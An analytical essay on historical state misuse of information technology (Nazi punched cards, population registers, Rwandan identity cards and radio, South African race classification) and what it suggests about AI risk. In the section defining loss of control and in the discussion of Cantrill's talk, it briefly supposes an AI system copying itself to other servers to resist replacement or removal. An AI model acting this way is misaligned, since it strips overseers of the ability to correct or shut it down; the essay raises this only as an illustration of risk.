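# Historical precedents of state misuse of information technology and what they show about AI risk

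## What the argument from history claims, and the terms it needs

For thousands of years, governments have kept records on the people they rule, and some have used those records to find, deport or kill part of the population. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to that history for guidance. Five examples recur: the punched-card machines of Nazi Germany, the population registers of the countries it occupied, the 1940 United States census, the files of the Stasi (East Germany's secret police) and recent government software that billed welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

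The writers draw different conclusions from these examples. Some hold that the danger of AI lies in rulers, since in the past people gave the orders and the machines only sped up the work. Others hold that the danger lies in the design of the systems. They argue that once a government has built a system that sorts everybody by race or religion, much of the harm is already in place, whoever governs next. A third group expects both the familiar abuse by people in power and the new danger of AI systems that nobody can control.

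Much policy depends on who is right. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill holds one of the strongest versions of the first position. In *What punch cards teach us about AI risk* (2023), he draws on Edwin Black's book *IBM and the Holocaust* and calls the fear that AI will destroy humanity by itself "worse than nonsense", because it distracts from the ways people may abuse AI. He would enforce existing laws against companies that break them, and he rejects any ban on developing certain kinds of program. Someone who expects AI systems to escape control would need to go further than enforcing existing laws.

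### Political and technical danger

Political danger is harm that comes from what governments, firms or officials choose to do with a technology. One example is a group of Chinese databases that work as their owners want them to. A Human Rights Watch report covered by The Outline described how police and Communist Party agents pool data from phones, computers and travel checks in these databases and use them to track citizens, many of them Uyghurs.

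Technical danger is harm that comes from a system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks pneumonia patients by urgency. Its makers trained it on old records in which asthmatics had mostly survived because they had gone straight to intensive care. The program therefore puts asthmatics near the bottom, and they are neglected, though neither its makers nor the hospital intended that.

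Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system that runs a company's servers could copy itself to machines elsewhere when the staff try to replace it, and the staff could be unable to find the copies.

Power concentration occurs when AI lets a person or small group gain or keep power without the consent of others. For example, a president might replace soldiers and police with AI systems that obey only him, then stay in office after his term ends because no human officers would be left to refuse his orders. Since the systems do exactly as he asks, power concentration is an extreme form of political danger, whereas loss of control is an extreme form of technical danger. Both could happen in the same case if the systems later stopped obeying him.

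### How punched cards and registers work

A punched-card system is a way of counting quickly. In a census, an enumerator goes door to door and writes each household's answers on a form. A clerk then records each person's answers as holes in a paper card. Each position on the card stands for one possible answer, such as "female" or "born abroad", and a hole there means yes.

Herman Hollerith, a former employee of the American census office, devised the system that the office used in 1890. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, a clerk laid each punched card in a press like a waffle iron and pulled down the lid. Wherever the card had a hole, a spring-loaded pin passed through it into a small well of mercury, closing an electrical circuit that moved the hand of a matching dial. The tabulator had 40 dials. It also indicated which drawer of a sorting table the card should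 go into for the next count.

German machines of the 1930s reversed the order. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, a sorter first arranged the cards by a chosen criterion, and a separate tabulator then counted them. To learn how many carpenters over forty lived in a district, clerks would sort the district's cards by occupation, take out the carpenters, sort those by age, and run the cards for those over forty through the tabulator.

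Hollerith's machines made tabulating census data much faster, but transferring it to cards only modestly faster. Before the 1890 census, the census office held a contest using data from four areas of St. Louis. Hollerith took 72.5 hours to transfer the data, against 100.5 for his nearest rival, and 5.5 hours to prepare the tabulations, against 44.5 for the next best. Punching cards by hand was the bottleneck. A clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, while an experienced operator could put 80 a minute through the tabulator, so the machine could process a clerk's daily output in a little over six minutes.

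Hollerith's machines produced counts. The holes in the cards stood for demographic categories, so to find any one of "214 carpenters", someone had to go back to the original forms, which gave people's addresses only as of census day. Later machines could handle letters as well as digits, but Cantrill notes that one important model, the IBM 405 "alphabetizer", was not common in Europe.

A population register, by contrast, is a continuously updated official record of each resident, usually with the current address. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Population registers* gives a 1969 definition based on "continuous recording" of selected information about every resident, and lists the ordinary uses: taxation, voting, schooling, military service, welfare, and reference by police and courts. Clerks change entries when people move, and people have their own reasons to keep their entries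 right, because school places and benefits depend on them. A register therefore tends to be most accurate where people need it most, and that accuracy is useful to a murderous administration as well as an honest one.

A population register does not require a computer, since a town clerk can find a person's street by looking up the name in a drawer of index cards. In *Population Registers*, Østby counts the old parish registers of Europe as early examples, and writes that the electronic format, normal since the 1960s, makes registers more useful but is not a prerequisite for a good one.

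The clearest illustration comes from Arizona in 1884, four years before Hollerith's contest. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, quote a memoir of the San Carlos Indian Reservation, where the authorities took a complete census and gave each person they recorded a numbered brass tag. The tag's shape showed the person's tribe, and a letter showed the band. Each man had to wear his tag at all times. An officer looking for deer poachers once walked silently down a line of men, read their tags and picked out the ones he wanted. Brass tags and written records were enough to single out a person, which a tabulating machine by itself could not do.

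### Three levels of data

Seltzer, a statistician with decades of experience in national and international agencies, and Anderson, a historian of the American census, use the term "population data system" for both kinds of record. The term covers any census, survey or register that collects uniform information about a population. They compare these systems by how finely the data divide the population.

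Macrodata are totals for large areas, such as a country, a province or a big city. Mesodata are counts for areas, such as a city block, that are small enough for the counts to guide operations on the ground. Microdata are records of named or otherwise identifiable individuals. The line between macrodata and mesodata depends on the place and the purpose. Seltzer and Anderson point out that the number of minority residents in a small village may be enough to act on, while the same figure for a large city is not.

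Take an invented city of 600,000 people in 3,000 blocks of 200 each, with a minority of 12,000 whom the government wants to arrest.

With only the city total, the police can estimate how many officers, trucks and prison places they need, and a minister can cite the figure in a speech. But the police do not know where to send the trucks. If they knock on doors at random, one resident in fifty will belong to the minority.

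Suppose the police now have a count for each block, and half the minority lives in just 50 blocks. Those blocks hold 10,000 people, one-sixtieth of the city, and 6,000 of them, or three in five, belong to the minority. The police can seal off the blocks and check everybody inside. The other 6,000 members of the minority are safer because they live scattered among 590,000 residents, where they make up about one person in a hundred, and block counts are of little help in finding them.

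A named list with addresses removes that protection. The police can use it to find the only minority family on a street. They can also check off names and see who is missing, which they can't do with a count. Addresses from an old census go out of date as people move, whereas a register keeps them current. The political scientist James C. Scott calls what the government gains "legibility", meaning how far a state can see, name and locate its subjects through standard records.

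The harm that data can do at a given level of detail therefore depends on how people live. For a segregated minority, a count of residents by block may do nearly as much damage as a list of names. Yet Seltzer warned in *Official Statistics and Statistical Ethics* that legal protection in the United States covers only identifiable microdata.

Real data requests have also moved from totals to small areas. Seltzer's *Statistics and Counterterrorism* describes two tabulations that the Census Bureau prepared for what became the customs division of the Department of Homeland Security. The first, from August 2002, listed cities with more than 1,000 Arab Americans, and the second, from December 2003, broke the Arab American population down by ZIP code and country of origin. Customs officials said they wanted to know which airports needed signs in Arabic, and the department later stated that it had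 neither used nor kept the data. The episode does not prove abuse, but the second table was much more detailed than a decision about airport signs required.

### The ten cases

Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases of misuse or attempted misuse of population data systems. In some, officials used the data in a major human rights abuse, and in others, statistical authorities tried to extend their systems when misuse was highly likely. Six cases concern the Holocaust, in countries including Germany, Poland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The other four concern the removal of American Indians from their lands, the internment of Japanese Americans, forced migration in the Soviet Union, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

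The cases differ in how officials used, or proposed to use, population data. In France and Norway, the heads of the statistical agencies proposed large new data collections under German occupation or influence, which Seltzer and Anderson treat as exposing people to further risk. Soviet officials used census microdata to pick out minorities, though by 1937 Stalin apparently got names from other sources and used the census mainly for totals. American census officials supplied block counts and a senior member of staff to the army in 1942, but it was unproven when Seltzer and Anderson wrote whether they also gave out names. In Rwanda, the organizers of the killing drew on a register that classed everyone by ethnicity, but Seltzer and Anderson concede that its exact role still needed study.

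Rwanda gives some support to the view that the design of a system matters. In the 1930s the Belgian colonial administration used registration to help fix the categories "Hutu" and "Tutsi", which had been fairly loose. This was sixty years before anybody used the register to plan killings. Seltzer and Anderson nonetheless conclude that numbers and the systems that produce them are "morally neutral", and place the responsibility with the people who use them. They judge that bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal were stronger motives in the twentieth-century cases than ideology, patriotism and fear.

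The survey shows that such misuse has happened under very different governments. It cannot show how often registers and censuses lead to abuse, because a list of misuses leaves out every system that officials used only for taxes and schools. It also covers only part of the history that writers on AI cite. *On the Use of Population Data Systems to Target Vulnerable Population Subgroups* (Seltzer, 2005), a later summary of this research, excludes government investigations for security purposes in general, a category that includes the Stasi's files. Software that miscalculates welfare debts is neither a misuse of population data of this kind nor a security investigation.

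### The form of an argument from precedent

Getting from any of these cases to AI takes an argument, and the argument nearly always has the same form:

1. In a past case, a technology contributed to some harm because it had a certain feature.
2. AI has that feature too.
3. Therefore AI may contribute to a similar harm.

In Cantrill's version, the past case is the Nazi state's use of IBM equipment. The shared feature is that technology multiplies the force of the people who use it, "for both better and ill". He concludes that the risks of AI are human ones.

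An argument of this kind can fail because the history is wrong. The usual weak point is the counterfactual effect, the difference a technology made compared with what would have happened without it. A technology can be used heavily in a crime and still change the outcome very little. Cantrill accepts Black's judgment that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, but he also describes punched cards as an essential tool. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* disputes part of the popular account, reporting that the perpetrators found their victims through paper records and local knowledge.

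AI may also lack the shared feature, and this depends heavily on which feature the writer picks. AI plainly makes it easier to find people in a large population. The comparison is much shakier if the feature is that the technology does nothing until an operator acts. Hollerith's tabulator stood idle until a clerk closed the press, whereas an AI system that plans and carries out a long task takes many steps that no person has chosen individually.

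A writer may also draw a broader conclusion than the case supports. One well-documented abuse is enough to show that political danger is real. To show that it is the *main* danger of AI, a writer has to compare it with technical danger, and the old machines provide almost no evidence for that comparison. A tabulator could miscount but could not resist being switched off, so its record contains no evidence for or against the risk of losing control of AI. Likewise, the novelty of AI gives those who most fear loss of control no reason to expect that rulers will stop misusing the technology they have.

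## The view that the danger is people misusing AI

Bryan Cantrill, who started the computer company Oxide, argued twice in the autumn of 2023 that the danger of AI lies in the people who use it. He first did so in a conference talk, *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), and then in his essay on punched cards. The essay supplies the history, while the talk explains why he thinks AI will not act on its own. Put together, the argument runs like this:

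1. Technology multiplies the power of people, for good and ill.
2. Genocide, the worst thing people do, takes organization and communication, and technology helps with both.
3. The people who direct or knowingly supply a crime are responsible for it, and blaming the machine absolves them.
4. AI programs have no will of their own and cannot build weapons unaided, so AI is dangerous mainly through its users.
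5. Fear of AI acting alone distracts from that abuse.
6. Governments should therefore enforce existing laws against those who break them, and should not ban kinds of program.

Cantrill thinks technology can do harm. Besides punched cards, he cites radio in the Rwandan genocide and Facebook in the killing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. He would not have stopped the development of tabulators or kept radio out of Rwanda, but he blames IBM for supplying the Nazis, Facebook for ignoring the growing violence, and the United Nations for failing to destroy the Rwandan transmitters. He also scorns "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible and who, in his view, refuse to consider any bad effects.

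### What Cantrill takes from the history of IBM

Cantrill takes his history from Edwin Black, and historians dispute parts of Black's account. Cantrill emphasizes that IBM rented out its machines instead of selling them and that it alone made the cards they used. Customers therefore needed IBM for as long as they used the machines, and IBM could have stopped supplying them, whereas someone who sells a rifle has no further say in what the buyer does with it.

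IBM also owned most of the German business. According to American Heritage's *Hitler and IBM*, a salesman named Willy Heidinger licensed Hollerith's patents in 1910 and founded the German company Dehomag. When Dehomag was going bankrupt after the First World War, Thomas J. Watson, the head of what became IBM, bought it out and left Heidinger with 10 percent.

According to Cantrill, Dehomag claimed the right in September 1939, after the invasion of Poland, to lease out some advanced machines that belonged to IBM's Austrian company. Watson resisted, but only because he wanted the remaining tenth of Dehomag in exchange, which would have given IBM full ownership. Dehomag refused, and he eventually let it have the machines. Since Watson was able to hold back machines as a bargaining tactic, he could presumably have tried to hold them back on principle.

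IBM has said that it did not know how the Nazis used its equipment. Cantrill finds this hard to believe, because Watson managed the subsidiary closely through Switzerland during the war. The company knew where its machines were, including those in concentration camps, and after the war it recovered the machines and the profits they earned.

Seltzer and Anderson, like Cantrill, hold people responsible. But they fault officials even for proposing new data collections under German occupation, so in their view building a system can be wrong when the builders can foresee who will get hold of it. Cantrill's essay barely discusses that kind of wrong, because he blames a supplier who puts profit above everything else.

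### What the concession does to the argument

Like Black, Cantrill concedes that the Holocaust would have happened without IBM. Yet he writes in *What punch cards teach us about AI risk* that information management was "essential to every aspect of the Nazi war machine". If "essential" means that the Holocaust could not have happened without it, he contradicts himself. The two statements are consistent only if the machines made the Holocaust larger or faster without causing it.

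Black's concession seems to cover whether the Holocaust would have happened without IBM, and leaves open how many people the Nazis would have killed. In his own summary in *The Nazi Party*, he writes that IBM "greatly enhanced and energized" Hitler's quest. The publisher of his *IBM and the Holocaust* goes further, claiming in its description of the book that Hitler could reach so many victims only with IBM's help.

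IBM can still be morally guilty even if the Holocaust would have happened without its tabulators, just as someone who drives robbers to a bank is guilty even if the robbers would otherwise have taken a taxi. The point also partly supports Cantrill's case against bans, since a ban on tabulators in the 1920s would probably not have prevented the Holocaust. But by the same reasoning, prosecuting IBM, the kind of remedy he favors, would not have prevented it either.

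The concession most weakens the case as evidence of how dangerous technology is, because that depends on how large the multiplier was. If IBM's machines raised the number of victims by 5%, the danger was almost entirely political, but if they doubled it, the machines were a large part of the danger. Cantrill gives no figure for IBM's machines, but there is an estimate for his Rwandan example.

### How much radio multiplied the violence in Rwanda

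Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over the Rwandan government organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi.

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) set out to measure how much violence the station caused. He compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. A simple comparison of places with and without reception would have been misleading, because the main transmitter stood in the extremists' political heartland and those places differed in other ways too.

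He estimated reception with radio engineering software that predicts the signal in each 90-by-90-meter square. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Nationwide, there were about 77,000 prosecutions for organized violence, chiefly by militias, and about 433,000 for violence by ordinary civilians. His sample covered 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

Full reception of RTLM raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69 percent, compared with no reception. Because most villages had poor reception, the national effect was much smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of all participation, or some 51,000 of the people prosecuted, and 29 percent of militia violence. Most of the effect on militia violence was in villages near those with reception, which fits accounts of militiamen crossing into neighboring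 villages to recruit. In Cantrill's terms, RTLM multiplied total participation by about 1.1 and militia participation by about 1.4.

These are counts of perpetrators. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the station caused about 50,000 deaths if deaths rose in line with prosecutions, an assumption he calls speculative.

Two of his other results fit Cantrill's view, because they show that the same kind of equipment had different effects depending on who was broadcasting and who was listening. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the government station, had no measurable effect on violence. It carried some anti-Tutsi propaganda, but far less extreme than RTLM's. RTLM's effect was weaker where more heads of Hutu households had some primary education.

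Other researchers doubt that the effect was this large, or that anyone can measure it this way. Before the study came out, the political scientist Scott Straus had argued against the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of that work, compares four possible maps of the station's range with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of the communes. None of the maps clearly fits the dates, and violence started at once in some regions that probably had little or no reception. Straus accepts that attacks followed broadcasts naming particular people and places, mostly around the capital. But the judgment of the international tribunal that tried the station's founders lists only about ten such cases, and even twenty times as many would be a tiny share of the killing. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" effect.

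An estimate of 10 percent is not far from that. The two men disagree more about what a comparison of villages can establish than about the size of the effect. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, an early comment on Yanagizawa-Drott's working paper, points out that for Straus the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. All the villages in the study were in a country where the government was already organizing massacres, so the study can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

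Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening, since a village with almost no reception on the map could have had many listeners. Rwandans often farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys, and studies from Zambia and Kenya describe people carrying radios to the fields. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then told people what he had heard.

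Danning also tested the original model on Yanagizawa-Drott's data. Given two randomly chosen villages, it identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time. Without the radio variable, it did so 64.5 percent of the time, so including radio reception did not improve its predictions. Danning did this work as an employee of a free-speech organization, which has an interest in the answer, though he published his data for others to check.

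His criticisms make the 10 percent figure less certain but do not show that it is too high. Random errors in measuring who listened would tend to make a real effect look smaller. A modest effect can also barely improve a model's predictions when most of the differences between villages have other causes.

The most serious challenge comes from Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*. Using what they describe as more accurate data on coverage and participation, they find no significant link between RTLM coverage and the number of people who took part, but they do find that violence was more likely to break out immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped assemble a first local group of killers large enough to start the violence.

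Rwanda supports a weaker claim than Cantrill's, which is that technology is an "essential tool" of genocide. Even the highest of these estimates attributes only about a tenth of the participation to RTLM. The station may have affected when the killing started more than how many people joined in. It also isn't safe to apply the figure to punched cards or AI. A radio station multiplies power by recruiting and coordinating people, whereas a tabulator saves clerks time, so a large effect in one case is no evidence of a large effect in the other.

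### Why Cantrill thinks AI will not act alone

Even a large multiplier would not show that people are the *main* danger of AI. Cantrill also has to show that AI is unlikely to do great harm by itself, which is what his talk is largely about.

He starts from the fear that AI will kill everyone. He says people who describe how this would happen usually imagine a program getting hold of nuclear weapons, designing a new biological weapon or inventing molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). He sets nuclear weapons aside because serious people have worked on controlling them for decades. The other two scenarios require the program to do engineering, which he argues takes more than intelligence.

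Cantrill's evidence is his own company's struggle to build a new computer. At one point the processor would not start and kept restarting its power-up sequence after 1.25 seconds. The power supply looked perfect, even when tested with the chipmaker's own tool. After weeks of experiments, including soldering wires to pins that should have made no difference, the engineers found that a voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but never sending the message that it had done so. Cantrill says that no amount of cleverness would have found such faults, because the solution was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. Finding them took persistence, curiosity and teamwork, which he thinks programs lack. In the podcast episode *Okay, Doomer*, Cantrill and Leventhal likewise argue that the hardware in such scenarios is extremely hard to get right.

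The story is good evidence that engineers cannot design complicated things purely by thinking, but much weaker evidence that a program could never run experiments, notice odd results and keep trying. Cantrill made that prediction in October 2023 without citing any tests of what programs could do then.

His argument also addresses extinction, which is only one form that loss of control could take. An AI system that copies itself to other servers and resists removal has escaped human control even if it never builds a weapon. Someone could accept everything Cantrill says about voltage regulators and still worry about this kind of escape.

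Cantrill is more convincing about the harms that are already familiar. In the talk he lists racism, economic dislocation and class, and argues that AI will make them worse as institutions use it to inform decisions about people's lives. His slides describe the main risk as abuse, "deliberately or accidentally", by existing structures. Because he includes accidental abuse, his "human" risks include technical dangers, such as the hospital program that put asthmatics last. Preventing such harm would take technical work on the program as well as better conduct by its users, though he could reasonably say that people are still responsible for buying and trusting it.

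Cantrill suggests that the fear of extinction is a comfortable distraction, because people who expect the world to end can stop worrying about racism or jobs. This is psychologically plausible, but he offers no evidence that attention to one danger has reduced attention to the other. A fear can also distract people and still be correct, so his objection is damaging only if he is right that the danger from autonomous AI is negligible.

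### Whether existing law is enough

Cantrill thinks the harm is in what people do, so in the talk he speaks of wanting to "enforce and expand" existing regulation. The law already forbids people to obtain fissile material or make a biological weapon, and he points out that it makes no difference whether ChatGPT told them to do it. Similarly, he says that if Uber put self-driving cars on the road illegally, the authorities should act against Uber. An advantage of such laws is that nobody has to predict what the next program will be able to do. He opposes a ban on developing certain programs and considers such a ban authoritarian.

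He supports this with an episode from Black's book. Cantrill writes that in 1943 a US Treasury investigator named Harold Carter had ample evidence that IBM was breaking the law against trading with the enemy, but that Watson was untouchable because he strongly supported the Allied war effort. Other accounts place the inquiry in the Justice Department, including The Nation's *Hitler's Willing Executives* and All That's Interesting's *IBM and the Holocaust*, which names the investigator as Howard J. Carter. According to The Nation, officials soon called off the investigation. Watson had excellent connections in Washington, and IBM had become a strategic partner in the war against Germany.

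Cantrill concludes that the government should have enforced the law. But the episode is also evidence against relying on enforcement. The statute existed and an investigator had the evidence, yet IBM escaped because the government needed its products. A government that depends on an AI company for its defense could have the same reason not to enforce the law against it. Cantrill also condemns IBM's business in Germany in the 1930s, but a law against trading with the enemy was of little use there, because the United States was not at war with Germany until December 1941.

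Existing law can also be used as an argument for doing nothing, as it was in the case of Rwanda. Yanagizawa-Drott recounts that Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the United Nations force there, urged other governments to jam RTLM's signal, which the US Department of Defense estimated would cost about $4 million. Opponents replied that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech, and American officials decided against it. Cantrill thinks the United Nations should have gone further and destroyed the transmitters, which would have meant acting against the machine itself and overriding the legal objections.

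## The view that systems of classification are political in themselves

Cantrill wanted the Rwandan transmitters destroyed because of who was broadcasting on them. Another group of scholars agrees with him that the danger of AI is political, but rejects the idea that technology is neutral until someone misuses it. In their view, a government or company makes a political choice when it decides which categories to sort people into. Clerks and machines then keep applying those categories long after the people who chose them have left.

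Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, is the best-known member of this group. In 2017, while at Microsoft Research, she gave a lecture, *Dark Days: AI and the Rise of Fascism*. According to its abstract, she planned to discuss how vulnerable groups could protect themselves if governments used AI for surveillance, harassment, detention or deportation. Because the lecture was about what people might do with AI, Cantrill could have given much the same one.

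Crawford (2021) goes further in *Atlas of AI*, rejecting the idea that AI programs are "value neutral calculators" that are equally innocent whether a school or an army uses them. She argues that companies and states build these systems mainly for their own benefit, and that the categories in them reflect this. Like Cantrill, she is impatient with the fear of a superintelligent machine, because she thinks people who hold it see power as something inside the technology and ignore the institutions around it.

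### Bridges and bombs

The classic statement of this position is Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" Winner, a political theorist, described two ways in which a technology can be political. In one, a designer settles a social question by choosing one design over the alternatives. His famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses, which kept poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. Such bridges continue to block buses regardless of what current highway officials think about race.

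Other technologies need a particular social order to work at all. A country with an atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command to control it, even if the country is otherwise democratic. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) point out in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* that Winner meant a practical need, like a car's need for wheels, and not a logical one.

The bridge story may be wrong. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that buses were banned from the parkways anyway and that other roads led to the beach. If so, the bridges made little difference. Winner's general point still holds, because there are clearer examples. Longo and Coeckelbergh cite Robert Rosenberger's work on benches with armrests that stop homeless people from lying down.

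They also describe a refinement by Jenny Davis, who thinks "require" is too blunt a word. She says a technology can demand, encourage, discourage, allow or refuse an action, and which of these it does can differ from person to person. A low bridge allows cars through but refuses buses. A register with a column for religion does not force anyone to persecute a minority, but it makes persecution much easier to organize.

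In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott argued that states often had to change society before they could record it. Many people once had no fixed surname, for example, and officials imposed surnames to tax and conscript the same person from year to year. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, draw on Scott for the idea that states centralize information as a precondition for administrative control.

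But Scott did not think legibility alone was enough to cause a disaster. He blamed the worst state projects on a combination of administrative simplification, excessive faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian government and a society too weak to resist. Writing about a wartime map of where Amsterdam's Jews lived, he noted that a government could in principle have used the same knowledge to feed them. His work supports the claim that records change the people in them, but it is weak evidence that records are oppressive by nature.

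### Identity cards in Rwanda

Before colonial rule, a Rwandan family could move between "Hutu" and "Tutsi" over time, partly because the terms reflected cattle ownership and closeness to the royal court. Belgian officials treated the two groups as races and favored Tutsi for schooling and government posts. To do that consistently, they needed to know who belonged to which group.

The historian Alison Des Forges described the procedure in *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999). In the early 1930s the administration registered the whole population and asked people to declare their group. About 15 percent said they were Tutsi, 84 percent Hutu and 1 percent Twa. Clerks wrote the answers into local records and onto identity cards that adults had to carry. Children took their father's group.

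The Belgians used the existing words "Hutu" and "Tutsi", and at first they mostly accepted what people told them. But they turned a description that might have changed with a family's fortunes into a hereditary entry in an official file. Some people still managed to switch, but it was harder once there was a written record to alter.

After independence in 1962, Hutu-led governments kept the cards and used them to enforce quotas limiting the number of Tutsi in schools and public jobs. This reversed the earlier favoritism without changing the cards. Cantrill could cite the reversal as evidence that whoever is in charge sets the purpose. Crawford's side could answer that every government inherited a population already divided in two and found the division useful. Both are right about Rwanda, since the cards did not determine which group would suffer but made it much easier to single one out.

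In 1990 the government announced that it would remove ethnicity from the cards, but it had not done so when the genocide began in April 1994. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded people's cards and killed those whose cards identified them as Tutsi. *How IBM Helped the Nazis and What That Teaches Us About Surveillance* (Thomas, 2019) uses the cards as an example of how data collected for one purpose can later serve another.

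No one knows how many deaths depended on the cards. They mattered most on roads and in towns, where the killers were dealing with strangers. In the countryside, neighbors generally knew who was Tutsi, and militiamen at the roadblocks also killed people who had no card or whom they thought looked Tutsi. The case for calling the cards political rests less on their use at roadblocks than on how registration had already changed the categories.

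### Race classification in South Africa

South African officials decided people's race rather than just recording what people called themselves. The Population Registration Act of 1950 set up a national register that assigned every person a race. The Act defined a white person as someone who obviously looked white or was generally accepted as white, but people who looked white did not qualify if their community regarded them as "coloured", the official term for people of mixed descent. A "native" was someone who belonged, in fact or by general acceptance, to an indigenous African people. Everyone else was coloured, a group that officials then divided further.

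The first classifications came largely from the 1951 census, in which enumerators had noted each person's race. People could appeal their classification to a board and then to the courts, and they could also challenge somebody else's. Board members inspected skin, hair and features, and asked about a person's friends, work and neighborhood. Some officials also pushed a pencil into the person's hair and treated it as evidence against whiteness if the pencil stayed in place, although the Act did not mention this test.

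In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star discuss the case of Sandra Laing, whose parents were both officially white. In 1966, when she was ten, officials reclassified her as coloured because of her appearance, and she had to leave her white school. The following year parliament changed the law to give more weight to descent, and she was officially white again, though nothing about her had changed.

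A person's entry in the register determined where they could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry. Black South Africans had to carry a pass and show it to the police on demand, and the government forced many of them off their land. According to Crawford, the ban on interracial sex had led to more than 11,500 convictions by 1980, mostly of nonwhite women. She adds that IBM, which built and ran the central database, often had to rearrange it because people did not fit the categories. The historians Paul Edwards and Gabrielle Hecht call this kind of practice "technopolitics", the design or use of technology to pursue political goals.

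South Africa is a harder case for Cantrill than Rwanda. He would enforce the law against people who abuse a technology, but in South Africa the law itself required the abuse. A clerk who applied the Act without malice would still have done the harm. An appeal could move one person to another group but could not correct the underlying mistake, because there was no true race for the board to discover. The remedy was to abolish the system, which parliament did in 1991.

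Even so, the danger here was political in the ordinary sense, because legislators wanted racial segregation and ordered a register to enforce it. The case shows that some systems have no innocent use, but it does not show that this is true of all registers or all AI programs.

### From race boards to training data

Crawford applies the same reasoning to the data AI programs learn from. To build a program that recognizes things in photographs, engineers usually start with a training set, a large collection of labeled pictures. The program finds statistical patterns that connect the pictures to the labels and uses them to label new pictures. Somebody therefore has to choose the labels before the program can learn.

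UTKFace, a training set from the University of Tennessee, contains more than 20,000 photographs of faces. Each is labelled with an estimated age, a zero or a one for gender, and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or Others. Crawford compares this to the apartheid scheme, and "Others" resembles the South African definition of "coloured" as whoever was left over. But nobody lost a home because of a label in UTKFace, and the comparison becomes serious only when an institution attaches consequences to the labels.

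A larger training set called ImageNet had 2,832 categories of person for a decade, including "debtor" and "kleptomaniac", which nobody can see in a photograph. Low-paid workers sorted the pictures at fifty a minute, and one woman lying on a beach towel was labelled a kleptomaniac. After an art project drew attention to the labels in 2019, ImageNet's creators removed 1,593 categories as unsafe. Crawford thinks this did not fix the main problem, because the set still treated a person's place in society as visible in a picture, with separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors.

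People wrote down the categories in these examples, but a program can also pick up a category nobody gave it. In 2014, Amazon began trying to automate hiring. Engineers trained a program on ten years of résumés from Amazon employees, most of whom were men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured". The bias remained after the engineers removed explicit references to gender, and Amazon eventually dropped the project. Because Amazon did not intend the bias, it was a technical danger, but Crawford gives a political explanation for it, which is that the company's past hiring had shaped the data.

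In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, an essay adapted from his book *Resisting AI*, the British academic Dan McQuillan (2022) concentrates on decision boundaries, the lines a program draws between people it scores as acceptable and people it does not. One of his examples is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. It sometimes counted drugs prescribed for a sick dog as the owner's, and it treated past sexual abuse as a sign of future addiction. As a result, doctors and hospitals refused painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis.

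McQuillan compares such classification to a "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the law during an emergency. A patient whom the system classifies unfavorably loses normal treatment without a hearing and may never learn why. McQuillan adds in *Non fascist AI* that these classifications hide decisions people once recognized as political.

A state can misclassify people without AI. Thomas describes a California police database of suspected gang members that included 42 babies under the age of one, 28 of whom had supposedly admitted to being in a gang. There was no procedure for correcting the entries. South Africa's race boards at least heard appeals, though the question they had to decide was absurd.

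McQuillan is less persuasive when he argues from the origins of the mathematics. He notes that Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed correlation and regression, were eugenicists, and he predicts that a severe enough crisis will reunite machine learning with ideas of racial superiority. He is right about the history, but it doesn't determine how people use the methods now. McQuillan himself cites an estimate that austerity in Britain was linked to 120,000 extra deaths, and researchers could hardly have produced it without the statistical tradition he criticizes.

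The historians' collection *Histories of Artificial Intelligence: A Genealogy of Power* (2023), edited by Syed Mustafa Ali and colleagues, also traces AI back to older ways of managing people, including hidden labor and colonial knowledge. Such a history can show that present arrangements came from particular choices and could have been different, but this does not by itself show that they are harmful today.

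The most extreme version of this view is that AI is a fascist project, a claim by the writer Jürgen Geuter that OSnews' *AI as a fascist artifact* quotes with approval. For that to be true of the technology itself, AI would have to need an authoritarian order to work, like Winner's bomb. Geuter's charge that a tech elite uses AI to control people is about who runs AI at present, not what the technology requires.

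### AI systems in democracies

In a recent study, Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, at ten stages from the first idea to current use. They looked for features that support authoritarian rule, such as categories that exclude minorities. They had expected large differences between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern by type of government.

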